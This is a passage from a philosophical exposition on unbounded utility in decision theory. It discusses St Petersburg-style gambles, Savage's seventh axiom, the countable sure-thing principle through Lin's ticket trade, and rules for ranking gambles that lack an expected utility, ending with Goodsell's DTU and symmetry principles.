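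We can regroup the terms because they are probabilities, which are never negative, so their totals are the same in any order. Reordering changed the total in the Pasadena game because that sum included both gains and losses. We never calculate an expected value for G, and the averages in the table only show that Ruth's preferences fit the assumptions.

The outcomes don't have to double in value. Suppose Ruth would trade any number of years of happy life for a 0.999 chance of ten times as many, as in the devil's trades. A gamble can give nothing with probability 0.001, or one year, ten years, a hundred years and so on, with each outcome 0.999 times as likely as the one before. Regrouping this gamble in a similar way also makes it better than itself. Beckstead and Thomas needed transitivity to get from the devil's trades to fanaticism. Here, a willingness to make every such trade contradicts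 Dominance without a long chain of trades or a comparison between a tiny chance and a sure thing.

A single infinitely good outcome doesn't cause this problem. Suppose the only possible outcomes are staying dead, living one more year and living forever. Someone might always prefer the gamble with the higher chance of living forever and use the chance of one more year to break ties. These preferences satisfy both principles. Nothing is twice as good as living forever, so the sequence of ever-better outcomes cannot continue past it.

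### Values without limit in both directions

Dominance is a strong assumption. Someone might reject it by treating all gambles like G as equally good, for example by valuing them all at ∞. Improving every part of G would then make no difference to her ranking. She would still rank G above every finite outcome, and she might be content with that.

This doesn't work if outcomes can also be bad without limit, as Ruth believes. Christiano's two-sided proof uses a sequence in which good and bad outcomes alternate and each matters more than twice as much as the last. In Ruth's case, the outcomes could be one happy life, three lives of suffering, seven happy lives, fifteen lives of suffering, and so on, with utilities 1, −3, 7, −15, 31, ... A gamble gives these outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, ... We can group its outcomes in two ways.

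| Grouping | Parts | Average of each part |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the first outcome | 1 with −3; 7 with −15; … | −1/3 |
| Set the first outcome aside | 1 alone; −3 with 7; −15 with 31; … | 1, then always 1/3 |

Within each pair, the first outcome is twice as likely as the second, so the pair of 1 and −3 averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × −3 = −1/3. Every part of the first grouping is worse than no extra lives, so the whole gamble should be worse too, but every part of the second grouping is better, so the same gamble should also be better.

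This proof needs only a weaker form of Dominance, which Christiano calls Weak Dominance. Under this principle, if every part of a mixture is better than one fixed outcome, so is the mixture, and likewise if every part is worse. A person whose values are unbounded only above can satisfy it by ranking all infinitely valuable gambles equally, above every ordinary outcome. If values are also unbounded below, the same gamble can turn out to be both better and worse than a single ordinary outcome.

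In a related version, the utilities are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, which makes the gamble much like the alternating St Petersburg game. Each pair in the first grouping is exactly as good as no extra lives. It seems that if every part of a mixture is exactly as good as some outcome, the mixture must be as good as that outcome too. But in the second grouping, the gamble is an even chance of one happy life or a mixture of parts that are each as good as no extra lives, which is better than no extra lives. So the two groupings again give conflicting results. Christiano finds it even stranger to give up this principle about mixtures than to give up Weak Dominance.

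A follow-up by Christiano weakens the assumptions. If the gamble's utilities are 1, −2, 7, −14, 31 and so on, each part is worth exactly 0 in the first grouping and exactly 1 in the second. The argument then needs only an even weaker dominance principle: a mixture is at least as good as an outcome if every part is, and at most as good if every part is. So the gamble is at most as good as zero extra lives and at least as good as one. By transitivity, zero extra lives would be at least as good as one.

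For values unbounded only above, the follow-up replaces Dominance with a version that never concludes that a mixture is strictly better. If each part is at least as good as the matching part, the mixture is at least as good. The new proof also assumes transitivity, and that if one gamble is better than another, any genuine mixture of the two lies strictly between them. It compares

J = 1/3 X₀ + 2/9 X₁ + 4/27 X₂ + 8/81 X₄ + …

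K = 1/9 X₀ + 8/27 X₁ + 16/81 X₂ + 32/243 X₄ + …

Replacing X₁ in J with X₀ makes nothing better and raises the chance of X₀ to 5/9. We leave 1/9 of that alone and split the other 4/9 into parts that match the chances of X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, pairing each part with the outcome it matches. We then replace each even chance of X₀ or X₂ with X₁, each even chance of X₀ or X₄ with X₂, and so on. Every replacement is for the worse, and the result is K, so J is at least as good as K.

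But J also amounts to a 3/4 chance of K and otherwise X₀. For example, J's chance of X₁ is 3/4 × 8/27 = 2/9. None of K's outcomes is worse than X₀ and most are better, so K is better than X₀, and J must be worse than K. Ruth could avoid the contradiction by ranking all such gambles equally, but then she would have to say that a 3/4 chance of K, and otherwise nothing, is as good as K for certain.

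### Savage's seventh axiom

Savage's theory contains a related principle, although he didn't expect it to limit utility. His first six axioms, P1 to P6, are enough for expected utility to represent a ranking of simple gambles. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, he added a seventh, P7, to cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Under P7, if one gamble is at least as good as every possible outcome of another, it is at least as good as the other gamble. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least".

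Together with the other axioms, P7 makes unbounded utility impossible. The axiom seems harmless on its own, since it would be odd for Ruth to prefer a lottery ticket if her own plan is at least as good as every prize in the lottery. Wakker reports that Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered this consequence after Savage's book appeared in 1954. Fishburn included it in a book in 1970, and Savage added a footnote to his second edition in 1972. Kenneth Arrow found the same result for a similar set of axioms. Later statements of Savage's theorem, such as the one in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), include a bounded utility function in the conclusion.

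The proof again uses a St Petersburg game. P6 implies that we can divide the possible states of the world as finely as we like, so some events have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If utility is unbounded, we can attach prizes of utility 2, 4, 8 and so on to these events. Savage's theory requires a ranking of every way of attaching outcomes to states, including this game and an improved version that differs only in paying 4 instead of 2 in the first event.

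The improved game is better than the original by the ordinary sure-thing principle, because the two differ only in one event. But any St Petersburg game is better than any finite prize, so the original is better than every prize in the improved game. P7 then implies that the original is at least as good as the improved game, which is a contradiction. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* calls the seventh axiom "Boundedness".

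Ruth could reject P7, but she would then need a replacement, because Savage's other axioms don't guarantee that expected utility ranks gambles with infinitely many outcomes correctly, even when their expected utilities are finite. Someone could rank every simple gamble by expected lives and still prefer one life for certain to the game that gives one life per toss, whose expected value is two lives. Wakker's theorem avoids the contradiction by dropping the requirement to rank every possible gamble.

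### Fanaticism and prospect-outcome dominance

A person can avoid several of these results by rejecting expected utility even for simple gambles. Buchak's theory, for example, rejects the ordinary sure-thing principle, so Goodsell's proof and Savage's axioms don't apply to it. But Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism leads to a similar conflict without assuming anything about how to calculate a gamble's value.

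They start with prospect-outcome dominance, a strict relative of P7: if one gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than the other gamble. The ordinary St Petersburg game is a counterexample to this principle, since it is better than each of its outcomes but not better than itself. They show that every fanatic has the same problem by building a generalised St Petersburg game from the fanatic's own preferences.

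By fanaticism, for any good outcome x₀ there is some x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁, and otherwise nothing, is better than x₀ for certain. Likewise, a 1/4 chance of some x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, a 1/8 chance of some x₃ is better than x₂ for certain, and so on. If x₀ is one extra life, Ruth could choose 3 lives for x₁, 13 for x₂, 105 for x₃ and 1,681 for x₄. A more cautious fanatic would need larger numbers, but could always find them.

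The generalised game gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. Its 1/8 chance of 105 lives is, alone, better than 13 lives for certain. The rest of the game can only add good outcomes, so by statewise dominance the whole game is at least as good as that chance alone. By transitivity, the game is better than 13 lives for certain. The same reasoning applies to every prize, since the chance of the next one is enough to outweigh it. The game is therefore better than all its possible outcomes, and by prospect-outcome dominance it is better than itself.

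So a fanatic who accepts transitivity must reject either statewise dominance or prospect-outcome dominance. Beckstead and Thomas find statewise dominance more compelling. But they think it's hard to see how prospect-outcome dominance could fail when the value of the outcomes is all that matters, and they count the conflict as a serious objection to fanaticism. Buchak's theory faces the same conflict if utilities are unbounded, because her probability weights don't prevent fanaticism.

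The table lists what Ruth must give up in each case if she keeps her unbounded utilities. She could instead deny that her values have to rank the infinite gambles in the proofs.

| Theorem | Assumptions besides unbounded values | What must go |
|---|---|---|
| First-toss and second-toss games | Transitivity, completeness, both sure-thing principles, stochastic equivalence | The countable sure-thing principle, or completeness or stochastic equivalence for infinite gambles |
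| The same with a third game | As above, but completeness and stochastic equivalence only for simple gambles | The countable sure-thing principle, if she keeps the principles for simple gambles |
| Two games with different coins | Expected utility for simple gambles, transitivity, statewise dominance, the countable sure-thing principle | The countable sure-thing principle, if she keeps the others |
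| Christiano's regrouped gamble | Antisymmetry, Dominance | Dominance for infinite mixtures |
| Christiano's two-sided gamble, first version | Values unbounded above and below, Antisymmetry, Weak Dominance | Weak Dominance |
| Christiano's J and K | Transitivity, the "at least as good" form of Dominance, mixtures strictly between their parts | That form of Dominance, or the principle about mixtures |
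| Boundedness in Savage's theory | P1 to P7, including a ranking of every gamble | P7, or the demand to rank every gamble |
| Generalised St Petersburg game | Fanaticism, transitivity, statewise dominance, prospect-outcome dominance | Prospect-outcome dominance, if she keeps statewise dominance and transitivity |

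## How bad is it to give up the countable sure-thing principle?

Someone who keeps unbounded utilities can escape many of these contradictions by rejecting the countable sure-thing principle. Russell and Isaacs argue that she will then sometimes follow a plan that is certain to leave her worse off than another plan she could have followed.

### Lin's trade

Their example is Lin, who values every dollar equally and ranks simple gambles by expected value, as Ruth does with lives. Lin holds ticket A, for a St Petersburg game that nobody has played yet. A stranger in Long Beach has ticket B, for the same game played with a different coin, and offers to swap it for hers and pay her $100. The round trip costs $50, so Lin would end up with B plus $50. Since the two tickets give the same prizes with the same probabilities, this looks better than A, and she goes.

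On the doorstep, she learns that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so ticket B is worth $16. Her own ticket, A, hasn't been played yet and is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she won't give it up for $116. She ends up with ticket A and $50 less than she had that morning.

Lin first chooses whether to go. If she goes, she learns B's result and then chooses whether to trade. She therefore has three plans:

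| Plan | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | A |
| Go, then trade | B + $50 |
| Go, then keep her ticket | A − $50 |

At the start, her favorite plan is to go and trade her ticket, and her least favorite is to go and keep it. Yet she ends up carrying out her least favorite plan by doing what she prefers at each step. Staying at home dominates that plan, since it leaves her $50 richer however the coins land. A higher prize for B would not have helped, because any prize is finite and she would have kept her ticket whatever she read.

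Lin can't avoid the problem by denying that the two tickets are equally good, at least if her ranking is complete. If B plus $50 is no better than A, then A plus $50 must be better than B, and the same argument works with the tickets swapped.

### Paying to avoid information

If Lin had thought ahead, she would have realised that she would never make the trade, and would have stayed at home. Russell and Isaacs therefore change the story so that foresight costs her money. In the new version, the stranger will come to her unless she pays $50 to cancel. If he comes, he will tell her the result of her ticket, A, and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100.

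Once Lin knows what A has won, it will be worth only a finite sum to her, and she will pay the $100 to get the unplayed B. She can predict this, and she now thinks B minus $100 is worse than A minus $50, so she pays $50 to cancel the meeting. She avoids learning A's result because she doesn't trust what she would do with the information. If she had met him, heard the result and kept her ticket, she would still have A and all her money.

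### Three arguments for the principle

Decision theorists already use stories like these to defend the standard axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone whose preferences run in a circle. She makes a series of trades that follow those preferences and then pays to get back what she had at the start.

Someone with the preferences that Allais described can also lose money on a trip like Lin's. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays $2,400 if a ball drawn from 100 is numbered 1 to 34. A stranger's ticket pays $2,500 for numbers 1 to 33. She prefers the stranger's ticket and spends a dollar on the trip to swap. When she arrives, she learns whether the number is 34 or lower. If it is, her own ticket is worth $2,400 for certain, and if she likes certainty enough, she will keep it rather than take a 33/34 chance of $2,500. If it isn't, both tickets are worthless. Either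 way, she has a dollar less than if she had stayed at home.

Russell and Isaacs argue that if this counts against breaking the ordinary sure-thing principle, Lin's trip counts against breaking the countable one. Both travellers follow a dominated plan because of what they learn on the way. The only difference is that Lin's question has infinitely many possible answers, which is not unusual. For example, someone about to look out of a window has no finite list of everything she might see.

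Their second argument is about regret. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed a rule, named after Edith Piaf, that rational people never make a choice they can already tell they will regret. Lin can tell before she sets out that she will regret hers. The statistician I. J. Good proved a related theorem that, under ideal conditions, people who maximise expected utility never prefer to turn down free information before deciding. Buchak concedes that extra information is sometimes a disadvantage in her own theory, where the ordinary sure-thing principle fails.

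Russell gives a version of this argument that doesn't involve a series of choices. Suppose someone can take an option, leave it, or commit to taking it only if further information shows that taking it is at least as good as leaving it. The third policy uses more information than the other two, so it should be at least as good as either. But if the countable principle fails, taking the option can be at least as good as leaving it whatever the information turns out to be, and still be worse overall. The third policy then always leads to taking the option, so it is worse than leaving the option without looking, which Russell finds absurd.

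The last argument, also from Arntzenius, concerns advice. Suppose Lin has a friend who shares her beliefs and values but has also learned B's result. He can't tell her the result, but he can tell her what to do. It seems she should follow his advice. Whatever the result, he will tell her to keep A. She knows this in advance, yet she still prefers to swap.

This argument is less decisive than it appears, because another friend who had learned only A's result would always tell her to swap. Lin knows what each friend would advise, and she can't follow both. With bounded utilities she would never face this conflict, because if she knew that a friend would favour A whatever he learned, she would already favour A herself. So we can blame Lin's values for the conflict, as Russell and Isaacs do, or we can doubt that a person must always defer to someone who knows more.

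### What learning does to reflected values

The conflict matters for reflected values because careful reflection is supposed to include learning more. Suppose separate St Petersburg games determine how many lives two rescue programmes, A and B, will save. Ruth knows in advance that she will favour A if she learns how many people B will save, and B if she learns how many A will save. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, point out that someone in this position can choose what to prefer by choosing which result to hear. This violates a principle they call Preference Reflection, on which the value a person gives an option now should match the value she expects to give it later.

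Ruth's view of what matters doesn't change in either case, since a life still counts for as much as it did before. But what she would prefer if she were better informed depends on what information she would have. With full information, she would know both numbers and pick the larger one, but that doesn't help her choose while she knows neither.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept similar reversals in belief and admit that these count against their view. In their example, God picks one of infinitely many numbered planets, each equally likely, and the archangel Gabriel thinks there is an even chance that the number is odd. Gabriel then sorts the planets into groups of five, each with exactly one odd number, and asks which group contains the chosen planet. Whatever the answer, he will then think the chance is 1/5. Lin's probabilities for her coins don't have this defect. With the same probabilities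 but bounded utilities, her preferences would not reverse, so the reversal comes from what she values.

No real person could take in every possible result, and this limit does prevent the sure loss. If Lin can only understand reports of up to a billion tosses, she will keep her ticket after any report she understands. But if the report is too long for her, she will know that B has won an enormous prize, and she will trade. By her values, the tiny chance of making that trade is worth the $50 fare, so staying at home no longer dominates her plan. However, this is a poor defence of reflected values, because it depends on the limits of her memory, and reflected values are meant to survive the removal of such limits.

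### Infinitely many decisions

Arntzenius and colleagues defend unbounded utility by arguing that dominance reasoning is unreliable in infinite cases generally. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from the Garden. She most wants to stay, and after that she wants as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the first one, since one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

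If Eve must decide about all the pieces at once, her options are sets of pieces. Taking every piece is bad, although taking each one looks right when she considers it alone. No set is best, because she could improve any finite set by adding one more piece.

They treat a set of bets devised by Vann McGee in the same way. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and offers these bets, which continue without end:

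| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if it comes on toss 1 | $9 if it comes on toss 2 | 25 cents |
| 3 | $10 if it comes on toss 2 | $21 if it comes on toss 3 | 12.5 cents |
| 4 | $22 if it comes on toss 3 | $45 if it comes on toss 4 | 6.25 cents |

Each bet is favourable to someone who values every dollar equally, and the expected gains add up to $2. But anyone who takes all the bets is certain to lose $1. If tails first comes on toss 2, for example, she wins $9 on the second bet and loses $10 on the third. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many regard being open to one as a sign of irrationality. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that judging each bet favourable doesn't commit anyone to taking infinitely many of them together, just as Eve's judgement about each piece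 doesn't commit her to taking the whole apple.

They also point out that the bets can be split among many people. For instance, four people could share the second bet, each risking $1 to win $2.25. If each participant prefers more money to less and values each dollar equally up to a few dollars, everyone has a favourable bet even if their utilities are bounded. The person offering the bets still makes a sure dollar. They conclude that unbounded utility is not the main source of the puzzle.

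Russell and Isaacs accept that Eve is not to blame, but they deny that this helps Lin. Eve has infinitely many plans, and whichever she chooses, another is better. Lin has only three plans, and none dominates staying at home. The case against her needs only the modest rule that one shouldn't follow a plan if an undominated plan dominates it.

### Binding, separate selves and resolute plans

Another of Arntzenius and colleagues' arguments does apply to Lin. Suppose two tickets have prizes linked as in Broome's version of the two envelopes, so that whichever value someone learns, the other ticket has a higher expected value. She learns that the first ticket is worth $4 and may pay a cent to receive the second ticket's value minus the first's. The second is worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, so she expects to gain about 57 cents, and she pays. She then forgets the first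 value, learns that the second ticket is worth $8, and may pay another cent to receive the first ticket's value minus the second's. She expects to gain about $1.14, so she pays again. The two differences cancel out, so she has lost two cents.

Every choice in this game has a finite expected gain, so refusing to rank infinite gambles doesn't prevent the loss. Arntzenius and colleagues find no mistake in either decision. They say the person is unlucky that she can't commit irrevocably to her later choice in advance. The same thing can happen to two friends who agree to share their winnings. If each learns the value of a different ticket in a separate room, both will pay, even though neither can gain at the other's expense.

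This comes close to time-slice rationality, which Brian Hedden and others defend. On this view, no rules of rationality govern a person's choices across time. Her earlier and later selves are like two players in a game who each act sensibly but together do badly. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence doesn't depend on infinity. If it excuses Lin, it also excuses the traveller with Allais's preferences, and the ordinary sure-thing principle loses the same support. They add that their argument doesn't need rules across time, because it depends on what Lin endorses, whatever she later does. Before she leaves home, she endorses trading her ticket, and she also endorses keeping it given each possible result. This reply is especially relevant to Ruth, because her reflected values are defined by what she would endorse.

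Before she hears the result, Lin could sign a contract to trade. This would stop her from following the dominated plan, but she would have to give up a ticket for $116 when she valued it above any finite sum.

A resolute chooser needs no contract, because she picks a plan at the start and keeps to it even when it no longer looks best. In an example from Derek Parfit, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he can tell that she will pay him once they reach town. He leaves behind a traveller who would reconsider on arrival, so being resolute helps in some ordinary finite cases. Russell and Isaacs nevertheless call this approach "giving up", because decision theory would guide Lin in one special choice and never again. Arntzenius and colleagues don't rely on it either. They argue that if Eve plans to stop after a million pieces but can still change her mind, she will have a compelling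 reason to take the next one. Resolute choice would also save Allais's traveller her dollar, so, like the time-slice view, it weakens the case for both sure-thing principles.

### Must finite rules hold in infinite cases?

Anyone who wants to keep the ordinary principle and drop the countable one therefore needs a reason that applies only to infinite cases. Goodsell admits that the countable principle is extremely tempting but thinks its failure may be one more surprise about infinity. The St Petersburg game is better than every result it could have, which no simple gamble can be, so it would not be strange if a rule that compares gambles result by result failed there. Ruth could also keep the principle for gambles whose expected utilities are finite even when losses are counted as gains, because ranking those gambles by expected utility never violates it.

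However, she would lose what Goodsell considers the most natural argument for ranking gambles with infinitely many outcomes by expected utility. Russell also objects that it seems unprincipled to keep the ordinary sure-thing principle and drop the countable one when the same considerations about regret and information support both. This objection has less force against someone who accepts the ordinary principle for different reasons. Russell and Isaacs acknowledge that some arguments for the ordinary principle, such as those based on how a policy performs in the long run, don't extend easily to infinite cases.

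Recent work on infinite value doesn't remove the conflict. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps unbounded utilities and values the St Petersburg game at a hyperreal number larger than every ordinary number. A half chance of playing is then worth half as much as playing for certain. But every result Lin could read on the doorstep is still finite and worth less than her unplayed ticket, so she would still go home.

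The best reason for tolerating Lin's losses may be that the values behind them look reasonable. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who would give up a certain dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if it were a chance of enough extra years. Russell and Isaacs agree that his preferences seem fine, although those preferences expose him to everything that happens to Lin. They are even more moved by versions about saving large numbers of people from harm.

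## Can unbounded values rank gambles that have no expected utility?

If Ruth keeps her unbounded utilities and gives up the countable sure-thing principle, she still needs a way to rank games like St Petersburg and Pasadena. Philosophers have proposed several rules that extend expected utility theory to gambles with no expected utility, but each has gaps.

### Subtracting before averaging

The sweetened St Petersburg game pays 1 more than the plain game however the coin lands, yet both have infinite expected utility. Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory (2008) compares the games by taking the difference between their payoffs for each way the coin could land, then averaging those differences. Here the difference is always 1, so the sweetened game is better by exactly 1.

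The rule can also rank some gambles that dominance can't. The Petrogradskij game pays 1 less than the St Petersburg game if the game ends on the hundredth toss and 1 more otherwise, so it is better by 1 − 2⁻⁹⁹ on average. The rule also ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game, by 1.

But sometimes the differences have no average either. If Ruth compares the Pasadena game with utility 0.5 for certain, subtracting 0.5 from every result still leaves gains and losses that each add up without limit. The differences between two St Petersburg games played with separate coins also have no average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another case, from Martin Peterson, in which two games have the usual St Petersburg prizes plus a bonus of a free play of a further St Petersburg game. One gives the bonus if the first heads comes on the second toss, and the other gives it if the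 first heads comes on the third. The bonus is twice as likely in the former, so that game seems clearly better, but the average difference would be ∞ minus ∞.

Paul Bartha's version of the theory measures a gamble against mixtures of two others. For example, the game sweetened by 1 is as good as an even chance of the plain game or the game sweetened by 2, so it lies halfway between them. However, two gambles can have the same relative utility even though one is better. *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, a later paper, amends Colyvan and Hájek's version so that it extends expected utility theory without changing any of that theory's rankings.

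### Averages over many plays

Relative expectation can't assign a value to the Pasadena game. Kenny Easwaran, also in 2008, proposed one based on the law of large numbers. Suppose Ruth decides in advance to play the game a fixed number of times. If that number is large enough, her average result per play will almost certainly be very close to ln 2, or about 0.693, which Easwaran calls the game's weak expectation. At a price of 0.6 per play, she would almost certainly come out ahead over enough plays, and at 0.8 she would almost certainly lose.

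The expectation is "weak" because it depends on fixing the number of plays. If Ruth can decide after each play whether to continue, she can almost certainly make as much profit as she likes, whatever the price per play.

A gamble has a weak expectation if it meets two conditions. First, the average of all results no larger than t, in either direction, must approach a fixed value as t grows. Second, t multiplied by the chance of a result beyond that limit must shrink to zero. In the Pasadena game, the chance of needing more than n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, and the result after n tosses has size 2ⁿ/n. Their product is 1/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the game meets the second condition.

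In the alternating St Petersburg game, the result after n tosses has size 2ⁿ, so its size times its probability is always 1, and the game has no weak expectation. Bartha's Arroyo game, which gives 2, −3, 4, −5, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, …, has none either. Weighting its results by their probabilities gives the same sum as in the Pasadena game, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, but its large results are too likely for it to have a weak expectation.

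Ruth might also ask why she should care about long-run averages if she will play only once. For simple gambles, Independence gives her a reason to rank by expected utility even if she plays only once. Weak expectation needs similar support.

### Capping the stakes

Another approach is to cap every gamble at some level t, so that any result above t counts as t and any below −t counts as −t. The capped gamble always has an expected utility. If one gamble's capped expectation is at least as high as another's for every t above some level, we rank the first at least as good.

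The table compares three games. The last, Peterson's Moscow game, has the same prizes as the St Petersburg game, but its coin lands heads only 40% of the time, so long runs of tails are more likely.

| Cap | Plain St Petersburg | Sweetened | Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4.75 | 4.64 |
| 64 | 7 | 7.97 | 10.93 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 11.998 | 26.96 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 21 | just under 22 | 187.7 |

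As the cap rises, the sweetened game keeps a higher capped expectation than the plain one, and the Moscow game soon exceeds both. Suppose the Moscow game paid 1 instead of 2 for heads on the first toss. It would no longer stochastically dominate the St Petersburg game, which always pays at least 2, but its capped expectation would fall by only 0.4, so it would still rank higher. Relative expectation can't rank these games if they use separate coins.

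Capping doesn't always rank two gambles. In the alternating St Petersburg game, caps of 4, 16 and 64 give an expected value of −1/3, while caps of 8, 32 and 128 give −2/3. The rule therefore ranks the game above a sure −0.7 and below a sure −0.3, but doesn't rank it against a sure −0.5.

The rule also caps gains and losses at the same distance from zero, and its results depend on this choice. With equal caps, the Pasadena game's value approaches ln 2. If we instead cap losses at t and gains at t², it approaches (3/2) ln 2, which is also the total we get by adding two gains before each loss. So the choice of caps can change the value, just as the order of the terms can.

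### A theory built from axioms

Goodsell complains that much of this literature concentrates on ways of adding numbers and neglects the question of which principles of choice a believer in unbounded utility can keep. His own theory is called DTU, for "Decision Theory with Unbounded utility". The published version, *Decision theory unbound* (2024), aims to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. DTU has seven axioms:

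- Betterness is transitive, and every gamble is at least as good as itself.
- The ranking is complete.
- The ordinary sure-thing principle is true.
- Stochastic dominance is true.
- Every way of attaching outcomes to sequences of coin tosses gives a gamble that the ranking covers.
- Every real number is the utility of some outcome.
- Every outcome has a real-number utility, so none is infinitely good or bad.

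Under these axioms, the ranking of gambles depends only on the probabilities they give to each utility, and the sure-thing principle becomes Independence. The axioms also imply statewise dominance and require simple gambles to be ranked by expected utility. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded from their puzzles that rationality doesn't require choosing dominant options in infinite cases. If DTU is consistent, that conclusion is too broad, because a person can reject the countable sure-thing principle and still keep statewise and stochastic dominance.

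To show that the axioms don't contradict each other, Goodsell first sets completeness aside, except among simple gambles. He then ranks all gambles by their capped expectations, as described above, and checks that this ranking satisfies the other axioms:

- Simple gambles: once the cap is beyond every outcome, it changes nothing, so the ranking agrees with expected utility.
- Independence: the capped expectation of a mixture is the weighted average of the capped expectations of its parts. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble therefore never changes which has the higher capped expectation.
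- Stochastic dominance: if one gamble is at least as likely as another to reach every level, this is still true after capping, so its capped expectation is at least as high. If it is likelier to reach some level, its capped expectation is strictly higher once the cap is beyond that level.

Since there is a ranking that satisfies all these axioms, no contradiction can follow from them.

Completeness requires an answer even when capped expectations keep crossing. The alternating game's capped expectation is above −1/2 for caps between 12 and 24, below it for caps between 24 and 48, above it again between 48 and 96, and so on. At 12, 24, 48 and so on, it is exactly −1/2. To choose among these three sets of caps, the proof uses an ultrafilter, which is a collection of sets of caps that we treat as "large". It obeys four rules:

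- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The overlap of two large sets is large.
- For every set of caps, either that set or the set of all other caps is large.
- No set with an upper limit is large.

So exactly one of the three sets is large. If it is the set of caps where the game is above −1/2, the game is better than −1/2. If it is the set where the game is below −1/2, the game is worse, and if it is the set where they are equal, the game is exactly as good. The same method ranks every pair of gambles and preserves Independence and stochastic dominance, so all seven axioms are consistent with one another. Goodsell credits the method to Luc Lauwers, who had applied it to weaker theories in 2016.

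DTU still leaves many rankings open. If the capped expectations of two gambles keep crossing, DTU is consistent with either gamble being at least as good as the other. Even when equal caps on gains and losses would settle a comparison, DTU may leave it open, because the proof also works with different caps. The symmetrical St Petersburg game, with equal chances of gaining or losing 2, 4, 8 and so on, can be better than every outcome, worse than every outcome or as good as any outcome we choose. For instance, if the cap on gains is always twice the cap on losses, the game is worth exactly 1/2.

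### Expected utility as an extra assumption

DTU doesn't imply that we should rank gambles by expected utility even when they have one. A game that pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected utility of 2. Its capped expectation is below 2 for every cap, but approaches 2 as the cap rises. The ranking that Goodsell uses for the consistency proof therefore places the game below a guaranteed 2 but above any smaller guaranteed amount.

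We can avoid this by ignoring differences that shrink to zero as the cap rises. The resulting ranking satisfies DTU and agrees with expected utility wherever expected utility exists, so the axioms neither require nor rule out such agreement. Goodsell is reluctant to add expected utility as a further axiom because the most natural argument for it relies on the countable sure-thing principle.

But Ruth could appeal to a principle of continuity instead. Capping the game at 5 lowers its expected utility by 1/16, so if we add 1/16 to every outcome of the capped game, we get a simple gamble worth exactly 2. Capping it at 10 and adding 1/512 gives another. As the cap rises, the expected size of the difference between these gambles and the original game shrinks to zero. If the ranking respects limits of this kind, the original game is also worth exactly 2. The principle, which Goodsell calls L¹ Continuity,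 is consistent with DTU and implies expected utility theory. Wakker's requirement that every admitted gamble be exactly as good as some simple gamble would also rule out a game that falls short of 2 by less than any positive number.

### Symmetry

DTU allows the symmetrical St Petersburg game to be worth 1/2, which seems wrong, because its gains and losses match exactly. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, investigates three ways of changing two gambles together:

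- Shift: adding the same amount of utility to every outcome never changes which gamble is better.
- Scale: multiplying every utility by the same positive number never changes which gamble is better.
- Reflection: replacing every utility with its negative reverses which gamble is better.

The symmetry principles are about replacing outcomes with different outcomes, such as ones twice as far from zero. They add to the accepted point that utility has no natural zero or unit, which is only about how we label outcomes, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Goodsell constructs rankings that satisfy DTU but violate these principles, so they don't follow from DTU. The argument for them is that only the order of outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them should matter to the ranking of gambles.

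They also don't imply that doubling every prize doubles a gamble's value. An even chance of the doubled St Petersburg game, and otherwise nothing, is worse than the original game by stochastic dominance, because it has a 1/2 chance of paying nothing where the original has a 1/2 chance of paying 2. If doubling every prize doubled a gamble's value, the two would be equally good.

The reflection principle implies that the symmetrical game is worth 0. If the game were better than 0, its reflection would be worse than 0, but its reflection gives the same results with the same probabilities.

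A similar argument gives the alternating St Petersburg game an exact value. The game starts with the toss of a fair coin. If it lands heads, the game pays −2. If it lands tails, the player faces the same game again with every payoff multiplied by −2.

Suppose the game were better than −1/2 for certain. By the scale and reflection principles, −2 times the game would be worse than 1 for certain. By Independence, the whole game would then be worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2. So the game would be both better and worse than −1/2. Supposing it is worse leads to a contradiction in the same way. By completeness, it is exactly as good as −1/2.

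Nicolaus Bernoulli's shortcut used similar reasoning, but it failed because his game has no finite value. With the plain St Petersburg game, the same reasoning shows only that if the game is better than x, it is also better than x + 1.

### The value of the Pasadena game

The symmetry principles also support Colyvan's rule, relative expectation. Together with DTU, they imply the rule whenever the difference between two gambles has finitely many possible values. With L¹ Continuity, they imply the whole of Colyvan's theory. These principles then determine the value of the Pasadena game, using a slightly worse game that Goodsell calls Highland Park.

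| Tosses needed | Pasadena | Highland Park | Probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 8/3 | 8/3 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | −16/3 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 32/5 | 32/5 | 0 |
| 6 | −32/3 | −64/5 | 1/30 |

The terms in the last column add up to ln 2 in any order, because none of them is negative. By relative expectation, the Pasadena game is better than Highland Park by ln 2.

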